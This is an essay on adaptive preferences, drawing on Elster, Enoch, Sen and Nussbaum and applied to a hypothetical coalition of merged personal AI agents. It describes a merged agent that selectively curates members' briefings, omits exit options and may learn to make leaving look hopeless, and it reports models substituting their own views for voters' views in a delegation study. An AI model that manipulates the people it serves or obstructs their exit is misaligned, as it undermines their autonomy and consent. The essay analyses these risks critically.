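# Adaptive preferences and the wish to leave a coalition of merged AI agents

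## The merged agent and the members it serves

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds because the option they favour is available and the alternative is not, or seems not to be. For example, someone who can find work in only one town may come to think less of the others. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such a preference deserves. The question matters most when a person's agreement is supposed to justify the arrangement that limits their options.

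In one hypothetical arrangement of that kind, each person has a personal AI agent, many of these agents merge into one, and the merged agent selects what its members learn and which alternatives they see. Members who tell it every year that they want to stay may do so because the arrangement suits them, or because of what the agent has selected. Personal agents are much closer to reality than such a coalition. No such coalition exists yet, so every claim about its members is an inference from other cases.

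### Personal agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that navigate the internet on their own and increasingly work as personal assistants. It analyses them with the economic theory of principals and agents, which deals with what can go wrong when one party acts for another. The principal is the person an AI agent acts for, and an agent that acts for one principal is that person's delegate.

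The main hope for delegates is that they will lower transaction costs, the effort people spend finding each other, settling terms and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to cut these costs dramatically in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents as faithful representatives that keep adjusting to a person's preferences while they negotiate and verify for them. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, gives a more concrete example in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, where the delegate of a parent whose child has asthma puts a price on diesel fumes in their street, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay it or take another route.

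All of this assumes that a delegate can represent someone faithfully. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) notes that it is hard to elicit preferences that are complex and often contradict each other, and then to honour them over time. Political theorists who study parliaments have also long distinguished two kinds of representative. A delegate, in their narrow sense of the word, does what the constituents themselves would do, while a trustee follows their own judgement of what is best for the constituents. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gives up his judgement to their opinion betrays them. A personal AI delegate could work either way, by mirroring the preferences its principal expresses or by judging what is in the principal's interests.

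The choice makes a measurable difference. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had a language model write biographies of one hundred invented American voters. Four models then cast votes for these voters on policy proposals. In the mirroring condition a model simply predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee condition it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve the voter in the short and the long run, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. In the simpler of two versions that total was

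U = α · u(short) + (1 − α) · u(long),

where α is the weight on the short run.

On contested issues, trustee votes that gave more weight to the long run moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when not asked to represent a voter. Agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. It rose most for Republican profiles, from 19 to nearly 62 per cent, and fell slightly for Democratic profiles. Support for more immigration was 59 per cent under mirroring and 92 per cent under trusteeship.

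In its favour, trusteeship moved votes towards the expert position on issues where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent of profiles to nearly all of them. But the models' default opinions matched the experts' on all of those issues, so the experiment cannot distinguish better judgement from a model falling back on its own opinion. The voters were also synthetic, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well. The result does make it plausible that an AI system asked to judge people's interests will partly substitute its own views for theirs, and will do so most for the people who disagree with it.

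### Why one delegate each may not be enough

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) argues that even if everyone had a faithful AI delegate, each person would still face much larger players. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over work, decisions and even companionship, without any sudden revolt.

Kulveit starts with made-up numbers in which people hold 60 per cent of the agency in the world, companies 20 and states 20. He then supposes that every person gets an AI representative. It is hard to believe that companies and states would get none, given who is paying for the technology, and they can buy far more computing power for theirs. A person who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and the person can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects a cheap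 personal model to lose to the most expensive corporate one.

Even with equal computing power, personal AI representatives could be at a disadvantage against a company's AI systems. A company can design its systems to share information and work towards one goal, whereas personal representatives serve people who want different things and may fail to act together. Kulveit concludes that representatives help a little, but that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He adds briefly that nearly all purely economic remedies ignore where human preferences come from.

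One weakness in the argument, which Kulveit concedes, is that there is no good theory of how bargaining turns out between agents of unequal intelligence. His research group tried to study it experimentally but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of money. In the comments under *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader replied that representatives whose principals share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not hold all the advantage. Another proposed a government-run scheme in which every citizen gets an equally powerful representative and all the representatives debate in a giant parliament.

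Both replies point towards pooling. Krier imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents instantly forming a bargaining coalition when a factory proposes to raise its emissions, and naming one price for all of them. In a smaller version, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept from a developer, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Merging goes much further than these arrangements, in which every resident keeps their own delegate and their own property.

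### What merging means

The proposal comes from the computer engineer Wei Dai. His mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, because managers and staff have their own aims and someone has to monitor them for as long as the company lasts.

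Dai thought that two AIs could escape the second kind of cost. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it). In symbols, if the originals have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the new agent maximises

U = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U₂,

with a weight w that the two sides have agreed. They then hand over all their information and physical assets. Each side has to check the new agent only once, while they are building it, to make sure that it will pursue the agreed function. Dai considered this much easier than verifying the code of an AI that already exists. If the analysis is right, he wrote, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

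Less than two months later, Dai found cases in which the parties would refuse to merge. The first example in his *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) has one AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. A merged agent that maximised the average of the two scores would put everything into whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even by a tiny margin. The AI with the slightly worse prospects would foresee this and refuse. Both AIs would accept something close to a coin toss. But under standard decision theory, an agent never values a coin toss between two outcomes above the better of them, so the merged agent would have no reason to toss the coin.

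Differences in belief cause the same trouble. Suppose two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs one dollar, which would be worth 2 units if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying, which is more than 2. A merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45 per cent chance and expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, so it leaves the safe alone, and both original AIs would have preferred not to merge.

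A weighted average does not guarantee any party a share of the result. Dai's AIs protect themselves by working this out before they join, and after the merger no separate agent is left to do so.

Merging may also be difficult in practice, because today's AI agents run on neural networks and have no explicit utility functions to average. They might still negotiate a compromise and build a successor around it, but checking that the successor follows the compromise would be much harder than Dai's sketch suggests.

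In 2019 Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that if merging makes coordination easy, the ability to merge is part of what makes an AI competitive, so a safety method that removes it will put the AI at a disadvantage. For example, a corrigible AI, which lets humans shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not in the same way. A sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, adds that coordination can become easier without any merging of values if copies of one AI all serve a single person and take over large parts of an economy. Whoever owns such copies already has the unity that thousands of separate principals would have to bargain for, which gives those principals one more reason to pool.

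In Dai's proposal, as applied to personal delegates, a merged agent is a single AI agent that is formed from several delegates and pursues an agreed combination of their principals' aims. A principal whose delegate has joined is a member. Exit means that a member leaves the merged agent and has their own delegate again. Dai's proposal makes no provision for exit, since the original AIs give everything to the new one. His later point about corrigibility suggests that allowing exit would make the coalition a less dependable partner for other AIs, because its members could take back their information and assets.

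### Mara's yearly decision

Take Mara, one of 10,000 members of such a coalition. When her delegate joined, it handed the merged agent the money it managed and what it knew about her. Once a year the merged agent asks her whether she wants to stay. It also writes the briefing she reads beforehand and lists her alternatives. This is curation, which means choosing and presenting the information and options a person sees.

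Mara has ordinary reasons to think about leaving. If all members carry equal weight, her aims make up one ten-thousandth of what the agent maximises. Suppose a deal would lower her utility by 5 units and raise that of each of the other 9,999 members by 0.01. The others gain 99.99 in total, so the agent takes the deal. A delegate of her own would have opposed it. She may still gain overall from many such deals, because the coalition wins things that she could never win alone. Whether she does is an empirical question, and the merged agent has most of the information needed to answer it.

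The agent can affect Mara's answer through what she learns. Even if every sentence of the briefing is true, it might report that the coalition cut her energy bill by a fifth and leave out that the coalition accepted night-time deliveries on her street in return for something other members wanted. If the agent works as a trustee, the drift that Fulay and colleagues measured is also a concern, since the agent may have a default view on whether membership is good for people like Mara.

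The merged agent can also affect a member's answer by changing which options she has or thinks she has. It might offer her two kinds of membership, or departure with a six-month wait for a new delegate, and not mention a provider that could set one up within a week. The alternative would then seem unavailable even though it exists. It may also actually disappear, for example if the coalition has grown so large that independent providers can no longer find enough customers.

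Krier's market has a safeguard against this. He expects that when switching costs almost nothing, people will quickly spot agents that exploit them and leave. The safeguard depends on people hearing about alternatives from a source other than the agent they might leave. Mara's own delegate was such a source when she agreed to join, but she has none for her continued consent to remain.

Suppose Mara answers "stay". She may have found that the coalition serves her well. She may want to leave but believe, because of the list, that she would lose too much by leaving. Or she may have stopped wanting to leave because leaving looked impossible, a process the philosopher Jon Elster analysed as "sour grapes". The yearly record would show "stay" in all three cases. The last case can arise without the merged agent lying or intending anything, although an agent that can shape its members' wants may have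 an incentive to shape them.

Curation by the merged agent raises two questions. The first is whether it will change Mara's wish to leave into a wish to stay. The second is whether, if it does, her continued consent is still genuine. Experiments on people can bear on the first question, which is about cause and effect, but they cannot settle the second alone, because it depends on what consent requires. Even if curation changes her wish, her consent may be genuine, since people's wants change under outside influence all the time and most of their agreements remain valid. Her consent could also fail without any change in her wish, if she still wants to leave and says "stay" only because the briefing left out an easy way to leave.

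## Elster's account of sour grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, coined the term "adaptive preferences" in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), the first version of the third chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to a fable. In La Fontaine's telling, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, finds that he cannot reach them, and declares them too green. He changed his opinion of the grapes because he could not have them, though they were as ripe as before.

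Elster uses the fable to argue against utilitarianism, the view that an arrangement is good to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. If someone fenced off the vineyard, a utilitarian would count no loss to the fox, who does not want the grapes. But the fox lost interest because he could not reach them, so his lack of interest cannot justify the fence. Likewise, if Mara's answer in the coalition's yearly record is "stay" because leaving looked impossible, her answer cannot show that it was right to make leaving look impossible.

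### The mechanism and why it matters

Elster thinks it is very hard to live with wanting a great many things that one cannot possibly get. People who notice the frustration may deliberately try to relieve it, but more often it eases without any decision, through what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash). In Elster's terms, a drive causes this change without the person being aware of it. People who adapt also tend to want even less than they could get. They usually do so by downgrading what they cannot have, though they could instead come to value the available options more.

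Adaptive preferences make people more content, so it is not obvious what is wrong with them. Elster answers with a stylised history of the Industrial Revolution, in which x is pre-industrial society, y is industrial society, and z is a still richer industrial society. Before industrialisation, people rank x highest. Industrialisation then gives them larger wants, so they rank z above y and y above x, but they are more frustrated in y than they were in x. A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say whether the change from x to y was good, because the old rankings favour x and the new ones favour y, while a utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say it was bad.

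Elster rejects that verdict. He thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction, and he points out that we do not want to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers. But he admits that the argument has a gap. Some of the frustration might come from unrealistic hopes, and a utilitarian could fairly ignore that part, but there is no simple way to separate it from the frustration that comes from wanting more.

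The merged agent that Wei Dai proposed also adds up satisfaction. If it keeps the utility functions its principals had when they merged, their later adaptation doesn't affect its total. If it updates those functions as the principals change, as one would normally want a representative to do, a principal who gives up a hopeless wish can raise the total just as one who gets her wish does.

### Processes that resemble adaptation

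Much of the essay separates adaptation from other ways in which wants and possibilities can come to match. The closest to adaptation is character planning, which means deliberately changing one's desires to suit one's situation, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Suppose a man fails to get a promotion. If he finds himself thinking that the top job is not worth having, that is sour grapes. If he decides to make good use of the free time his present job leaves him, and learns to enjoy it, he has planned his character. He acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster thinks this can make people happier without reducing their autonomy. Mara might do the same if she accepted that she could not leave and set out to take an interest in how the coalition works.

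The line is harder to draw than the example suggests. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's book and thinks that none of them will do:

- Adaptation is "purely causal" and planning is not. But planning has causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. But most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish to eat or sleep, and nobody thinks them suspect for that reason.
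- Drives shape adapted preferences, while higher-order desires shape planned ones. But a higher-order desire may itself be the problem. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes and wishes that she had no such disobedient wants. It would be odd to say that she becomes more autonomous by suppressing the wish to leave the dishes alone.

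Colburn proposes that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the preference's true explanation. Character planning is never covert in this sense. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences that form covertly. So there is fair agreement on which cases count as planning, but much less on why planning should be better.

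Precommitment is a deliberate restriction of one's own options. Elster observes that some people marry to create a barrier against leaving each other on a whim. Their preference causes the restriction, whereas an adaptive preference results from one. But precommitment can turn into adaptation. Mara may have agreed to a slow exit when she joined because she wanted a coalition that other agents could rely on. Ten years later, she may still like the arrangement only because she cannot easily get out of it.

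Rationalisation and wishful thinking change how a person perceives the situation, while adaptation changes how they value it. The man who did not get the promotion rationalises if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability. Mara would be rationalising if she came to believe that independent delegates are all incompetent, and adapting if she simply stopped caring about having one. The fable is ambiguous on this point, since the fox in the French version is mistaken about the colour of the grapes.

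Manipulation differs from adaptation in who brings about the change. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who thought that giving people the desires you want them to have was the supreme exercise of power, and counted control of information among the everyday ways of doing it. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He follows the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that subjects in the ancient world came to glorify rulers they could not escape. On this view, rulers can induce such attitudes by how they behave, but only as long as they are not trying to. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects become content because it benefits them too, since they would otherwise find their situation intolerable.

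### The reversibility test

Elster separates adaptation from learning through experience by asking whether the change of preference can be undone. His example is a farm worker who would earn more in a factory but prefers to stay in the country. The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that such preferences usually come from past experience, so the worker's preference for the country may not last once he has moved. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer the city. Going back to the country would restore his old preference if he had merely resigned himself to wherever he lived, but would not by itself restore it if he had learned what city life is like.

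The same reasoning applies to Mara. Suppose she once wanted to leave, exit then closed or seemed to close, and she now prefers to stay. If exit reopens and she knows it, her preference should change back if it was adapted but not if it was learned. If she found out as a member that the coalition gets her far better terms than her old delegate did, she will still know that after exit reopens. Whether people's preferences behave this way is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied by closing and reopening options.

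Elster does not consider the test conclusive. Addiction also produces preferences that do not change back, so a stable preference is not necessarily learned. Mara might stay after exit reopens because years of having everything done for her have left her unable to direct a delegate of her own. To an observer this would look like learning, but it is closer to addiction.

How the option returns also matters. A person whose options change may stop adapting their preferences to what is available, or may adapt them to the new options. If someone moved Mara out of the coalition and barred her from returning, she might soon prefer independence simply because it was all she had. A fair test would therefore have to leave both options open.

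Elster offers another criterion that needs no comparison over time. If someone wants to do a thing and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the want, though other disreputable processes may have. He adds that the person must know about the freedom, which is the important condition for Mara. A right to leave that she has never heard of would not show that her wish to stay was unshaped by necessity. Even a right she learned of yesterday might not show this, if an adapted preference can linger for a while out of habit.

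He also proposes, "quite tentatively", a formal condition for recognising wants that a person has planned. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. Let P₁ be the person's strict preference when S₁ is what they have to choose from, and P₂ their strict preference when they have S₂. The preferences meet the condition if there are no options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster's condition allows a strict preference to become indifference, and indifference to become a preference, but it does not allow a strict preference to reverse. Suppose Mara preferred her own delegate to the coalition when she could leave. If she is indifferent between them now that she can't leave, she meets the condition, and indifference is enough to give her peace of mind. If she now strictly prefers the coalition, she fails it. Learning can also reverse a ranking for good reasons, so the condition is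 informative only if she has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

### What the preference is a preference over

Philosophers have since applied Elster's term to many cases that have little in common with the fox's, especially to people who accept their own oppression. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tightens the definition by asking which alternatives the person ranks below the favoured option. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose great music and chooses philosophy. If she merely prefers philosophy to law, her preference hasn't adapted, because she always had it. It has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to music, and would do so even if she could have been a great composer.

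Choosing the best of the remaining options is not adaptation. A fox who leaves the vineyard for a worse meal, still convinced that the grapes are sweet, is being sensible. So is a fox who could reach the grapes but decides that the climb is too tiring or dangerous to be worth it.

Enoch applies this to a woman who becomes the third wife of a man in a Mormon community, a case John Stuart Mill discussed. If she prefers this to staying unmarried in the same community, she may have picked the better of two bad options. If she stays because she would lose too much by leaving, she is again weighing her options, even if it is unjust that she faces those losses. Her preference is plausibly adaptive only if she would prefer her marriage even to life in a more equal society that was really open to her. Enoch thinks it will often be very hard to tell which description fits. He also warns that taking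 away someone's best bad option, without changing what made it the best, adds insult to injury.

A fox who has been misinformed about the grapes has an ordinary preference based on a mistake. But the fox in the fable believes the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them, which gives him a reason to hope they are sour but is not evidence that they are. Enoch therefore counts his preference as adaptive even though it rests on a belief. This blurs Elster's distinction between changes in perception and changes in valuation, but reasonably, since the same frustration can produce either.

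Enoch ends up defining a preference as adaptive if information about what is feasible has shaped or revised it, the options are the same as before, and feasibility has not affected how desirable they are, as it does when an option becomes more expensive. He does not require the process to be unconscious, and he thinks Elster's sharp division between adaptation and character planning is an oversimplification.

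A person can be content without meeting this definition. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on people with a permanent colostomy, who report higher well-being than they had expected but would still rather live without one. Their mood has adapted without changing their preference. High satisfaction ratings from the coalition's members would not by themselves show that they had stopped wanting to leave.

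### Four reasons for staying

Given these distinctions, Mara's "stay" can mean at least four things. One way to tell them apart is to ask her whether she would leave if leaving were easy and she would lose nothing by it.

| Why Mara stays | Would she leave if it were free and easy? | What would change her mind about staying |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition is her best option on balance | No | A better alternative, or a worse coalition |
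| Leaving costs too much | Yes | A lower cost of leaving |
| She has a false belief about life outside | No | Correct information |
| Her preference has adapted | No | An exit that really reopens, if she knows about it |

The question identifies the members who stay only because of the cost. The others all say no, so it cannot distinguish between them. Mara would probably also give much the same reason in each of those cases, that the coalition suits her better than a delegate of her own. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to correct her beliefs first, then open the exit, and see when, if ever, she changed her mind.

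The answers also depend on how Mara understands the question. If she imagines leaving for one of the alternatives on the merged agent's list, she may say no because they are all poor. She might say yes at once if asked about an excellent independent delegate. That change of answer would not be a sign of adaptation, because she would only have been choosing the best option on a bad list.

It also matters what a false belief is about. If Mara wrongly thinks that a new delegate takes six months to set up, she is mistaken about how hard it is to leave, and she will say that she would leave if it were easy. If she wrongly thinks that independent delegates get cheated, she will say that she would stay even if leaving were easy. If she came to believe this because she could not have an independent delegate, her case belongs in the last row of the table, and correct information may not be enough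 to change her mind.

Real members would often have several of these reasons at once. Mara could think the coalition is slightly better on balance, overestimate how hard it would be to leave, and want independence less than she once did.

### Whether adaptation is irrational

Even if Mara's preference has adapted, it may still be sensible. Enoch takes his first rough definition from Donald Bruckner, who wrote the best-known defence of adaptive preferences. Bruckner argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. People adjust their ambitions to their circumstances all the time, and a life spent longing for the impossible is not obviously more rational. In his view, the person's own appraisal of the preference separates the good cases from the bad. If Mara found out that her wish to stay began when she could no longer leave,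 thought it over, and still endorsed it, she would have good reason to act on it.

Bruckner concedes that he has not settled how much reflection this takes. Not just any reflection is enough, since people can endorse many irrational things, but requiring full information about every alternative is too demanding. This open question matters more for Mara than for most people because, when she reflects on whether the coalition is good for her, she relies largely on what the merged agent has told her about the alternatives.

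Enoch agrees that adapting is often a very good idea, and that it may be a way for oppressed people to survive, but argues that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for a preference. In his example, someone who would be paid a lot to believe that the number of stars is even has a reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, Mara will be less miserable if she stops wanting to leave, which gives her a reason to stop wanting it, but no evidence about whether leaving would be good. An adaptive preference is therefore irrational in one respect, even when adapting is the best thing she can do.

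He does not think this shows that Mara is to blame, that she would be better off without the preference, or even that the preference is less her own. To decide whether it is less her own, he asks whether injustice caused it. He also acknowledges that some philosophers reject his way of distinguishing right from wrong kinds of reason.

Dale Dorsey has argued that if the typical examples of adaptive preferences are a problem, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. In response, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* proposes that some adaptive preferences, though not all, involve a peculiar error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. Mara would make this error if she still said she valued her independence but now meant by it a choice between two kinds of membership. *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes adaptive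 preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires, and holds that only the first kind are irrational. So one can doubt that Mara's "stay" shows the coalition's terms are fair without calling her irrational.

### When another agent arranges the adaptation

Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. He condemns deliberate manipulation of wants outright because it violates autonomy. He finds adaptation harder to judge, because it reduces people's autonomy but may make them happier. In the coalition, though, the merged agent could use manipulation to produce adaptation. Suppose it leaves the one-week provider off Mara's list year after year. She is frustrated for a while, and then her own mind relieves the frustration, as the fox's did. The agent never lies to her or tries to persuade her that independence is overrated.

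Elster's doubts about rulers give little reassurance here, because they concern states of mind that nobody can produce by aiming at them directly, such as love on command. It is easy to remove options on purpose, and people's preferences can then change without further effort. Elster comes close to this case when he discusses Isaiah Berlin, who objected that if freedom were just the satisfaction of desires, one could make people free by conditioning them to lose the desires one had decided not to satisfy. Elster calls such conditioning manipulation and agrees that the resulting wants are not fully autonomous.

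Elster also rejects the idea that adapted preferences exist because they benefit the rulers, since the benefit does not explain how anyone came to have them. In the case of a merged agent, it might explain a good deal. If the agent learns from experience which briefings members have read before they renew, it will write more briefings of that kind, and some of them may work by making exit look hopeless. The benefit to the coalition would then partly explain why members see the lists they see, and so why they want to stay, even if nobody planned it.

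The reversibility test would still work on a preference with this history, as long as Mara heard about the reopened exit from someone other than the merged agent. If she then wanted to leave, that would be evidence that her preference had adapted. It would not show whether the agent had hidden the exit or the independent providers had gone out of business for a few years. To find that out, someone would have to examine how the agent chose what to put in her briefings.

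## The capabilities critique of adapted preferences

Elster's tests depend on the history of a preference. Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum start from a person's capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do or be. Sen's examples include being well nourished, being able to read, and appearing in public without shame. In their view, a person who lacks these things is badly off even if she is content and never wanted anything else.

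### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Researchers in India had often observed that a typical village woman would find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing her family's. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) rejects the conclusion some drew from this, that the idea of personal welfare makes no sense in such a society. Undernourishment is bad for a woman whether or not she thinks about her own welfare, and Sen points out that families often divided food and medical care unequally, sometimes so unequally that it affected whether women survived. He writes that "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived": a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare is unlikely to object to the unequal division.

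Like Elster, Sen thinks wanting little can save people a lot of disappointment. But it also hides their situation from anyone who measures well-being by happiness or satisfied desire.

His best-known evidence, from other work of the 1980s, is a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows, who were among the most deprived people in rural India, had come to regard poor health as normal. The figures alone don't prove this, because a widow who knew she was ill but thought it improper to complain would have given the same answer. In either case, her answer would be a poor guide to her health.

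Even so, Sen thinks that people's perceptions matter, because they affect what people get. He describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, in which the members gain by working together but have to divide the gains. Other things being equal, he expects a member to get a worse deal if

- she would fare badly if the cooperation broke down,
- she gives little weight to her own well-being, or
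- the household thinks she contributes little.

The lace makers of Narsapur in India, whom Maria Mies studied, fit this pattern. They produced for the world market, but employers recruited them as housewives with a spare-time activity. The women came to see their work that way too, and could not bargain for a just wage. In Allahabad, by contrast, most women in the cheap cigarette industry had more money and more say in spending it because of their work.

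Sen also compares regions of Africa and Asia, and finds that women tend to live longer relative to men where more of them are economically active. The correlation is rough. In Southern Asia, women's activity rate was 34 per cent of men's, and their lives were about 1 per cent shorter than men's. In Northern Africa, women's activity rate was 16 per cent of men's, yet they lived about 5 per cent longer than men. Sen says that no definitive conclusion follows from these data alone.

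A bad deal can also lead to another, since a person who gets less education or experience now will have worse alternatives later. This could happen to Mara if the coalition renegotiated its terms at each renewal. After years without running her own affairs, she would fare worse outside, so the merged agent could keep her while offering her less. If she had also come to think of the coalition's gains as her own, she might not mind. In Dai's original design, the parties fix the weights when they merge, which would prevent this particular decline. But a coalition that asks for consent every year may well revise its terms each time.

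### Women who did not complain

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, discusses women she met or learned about in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She found the abuse painful, but thought of it as something women have to put up with. After she left him, she depended on her brothers for money until a loan from a women's organisation let her repay them. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for many years. Men there earned more than women, and only men could move up to better jobs. Jayamma didn't protest or seem to think things could be different.

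The third case is a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their conditions. Afterwards they were much more discontented and asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An official who judged the programme by the women's satisfaction would have to call it a failure, at least until they received the water they had asked for.

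Nussbaum concludes that existing preferences are sometimes a bad basis for policy. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she adds that judging development by people's satisfaction favours the status quo, because people have already adjusted to it. This standard also counts people as doing well if they are in a pleasant state, whether or not they helped bring that state about.

Some critics argue that Nussbaum misread the women, who would have preferred clean water all along and put up with dirty water because they knew of no way to get anything better. If so, they had no deformed preferences to correct and mainly needed information about their options. How quickly they began to protest fits this reading at least as well as Nussbaum's. Similarly, Vasanti disliked the abuse and may have stayed because she had nowhere else to go. The cases are therefore better evidence that deprived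 people may not complain than that their preferences have changed.

### Deprivation without a lost wish

The village women may never have wanted more than they had, so Elster's account of how people give up a wish explains little about them. The capabilities critique still applies to them because they lack food, water and safety.

Suppose Mara enrols her daughter in the coalition at birth. The daughter has never had a delegate of her own, so she has no earlier wish for independence that she could have lost, or could recover if she became able to leave. Her case would therefore raise no problem under Elster's reversibility test. Sen and Nussbaum would still ask whether she could manage without the coalition. They would probably not worry about Elster's man who missed a promotion, provided he lacked nothing important.

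Serene Khader gives a definition that combines a person's condition with the origin of the preference. As Ingrid Robeyns reports in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Khader counts a preference as adaptive if

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing,
- it formed under conditions that did not favour her basic flourishing, and
- we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that did.

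Khader limits the definition to basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the details of a good life. The third condition requires a judgement about what the person would have wanted in a different life, which nobody can observe, so an outsider can easily substitute their own preferences.

Nussbaum's account relies more heavily on a list of central capabilities. For her, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want things on the list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. She presents the list as one that people with different ideas of a good life could all accept. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) argues that her account is nevertheless perfectionist, meaning that it relies on a particular view of what makes a life go well.

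Terlazzo has since proposed her own account, which sets standards for the options people have when they form a preference but leaves open what they may end up preferring. On this account, Mara could want to stay in the coalition for life without the preference counting as adaptive, provided she had decent alternatives when she formed it, which would require more than a choice between two kinds of membership.

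It is also unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Tania Burchardt studied people in Britain born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced which sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those who had the capability to stay. David Clark, who works on development, concluded that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support and is sometimes hard to interpret. Burchardt's result shows that disadvantage can shape ambitions in a rich country, but her subjects had experienced deprivation, and a prosperous member of a coalition might never have experienced it.

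### What a prosperous member could lack

Mara may be well fed, healthy and richer than she was before she joined. Membership could still reduce at least three of her capabilities:

- Judging the coalition without its help. She would need prices, records and other people's experiences that the merged agent did not select, and enough practice to make sense of them. If all her information comes through the agent, she can read every briefing carefully and still be unable to tell a good year from a bad one.
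- Managing her affairs outside it. She would have to know what contracts she has, how to instruct a delegate, and how to notice when it does a bad job. Ten years of leaving all this to the merged agent could leave her with none of that knowledge.
- Imagining another arrangement. If every list she sees offers two kinds of membership, it may never occur to her that fifty neighbours could share a small agent that any of them could leave within a day.

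Nussbaum's list gives these some support, since it includes practical reason (forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to pursue it), imagination and thought, and control over one's environment. But membership could also add to Mara's capabilities. The coalition might win a dispute with a large company that she would have lost alone, or do hours of paperwork for her so that she can spend the time on something she cares about. A fair assessment would have to count both, and neither Sen nor Nussbaum gives a formula for combining them.

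Nussbaum criticises the political philosopher John Rawls for comparing people's social positions by income and wealth alone, since a group can be fairly well off and still lack the social conditions for self-respect. She suggests that gay and lesbian people in the United States may have been in that position. Mara's case is only partly similar, because she could be in her position without anyone looking down on her, but her bank balance would not show whether she could run her own life either.

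Khader's definition is harder to apply to Mara. She meets its first condition only if basic flourishing includes being able to judge and leave the arrangement that manages her affairs. Whether it does plausibly depends on how much the coalition does for her. Nussbaum notes that it would be ludicrous for a society to worry much about everyone's capability to play basketball, but not about their right to vote. If the merged agent only buys Mara's electricity, her inability to buy it herself is closer to being unable to play basketball. If it handles her money, medical records, job applications and legal disputes, she depends on it for most of what she does, and her inability to manage without it is much more serious.

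A capability is an ability, so Mara can have the capability to run her own affairs without running them. Rich people have long paid others to manage their money, and nobody thinks them deprived if they can check the accounts and dismiss the manager. Mara loses the capability only when she can no longer take back control of her affairs.

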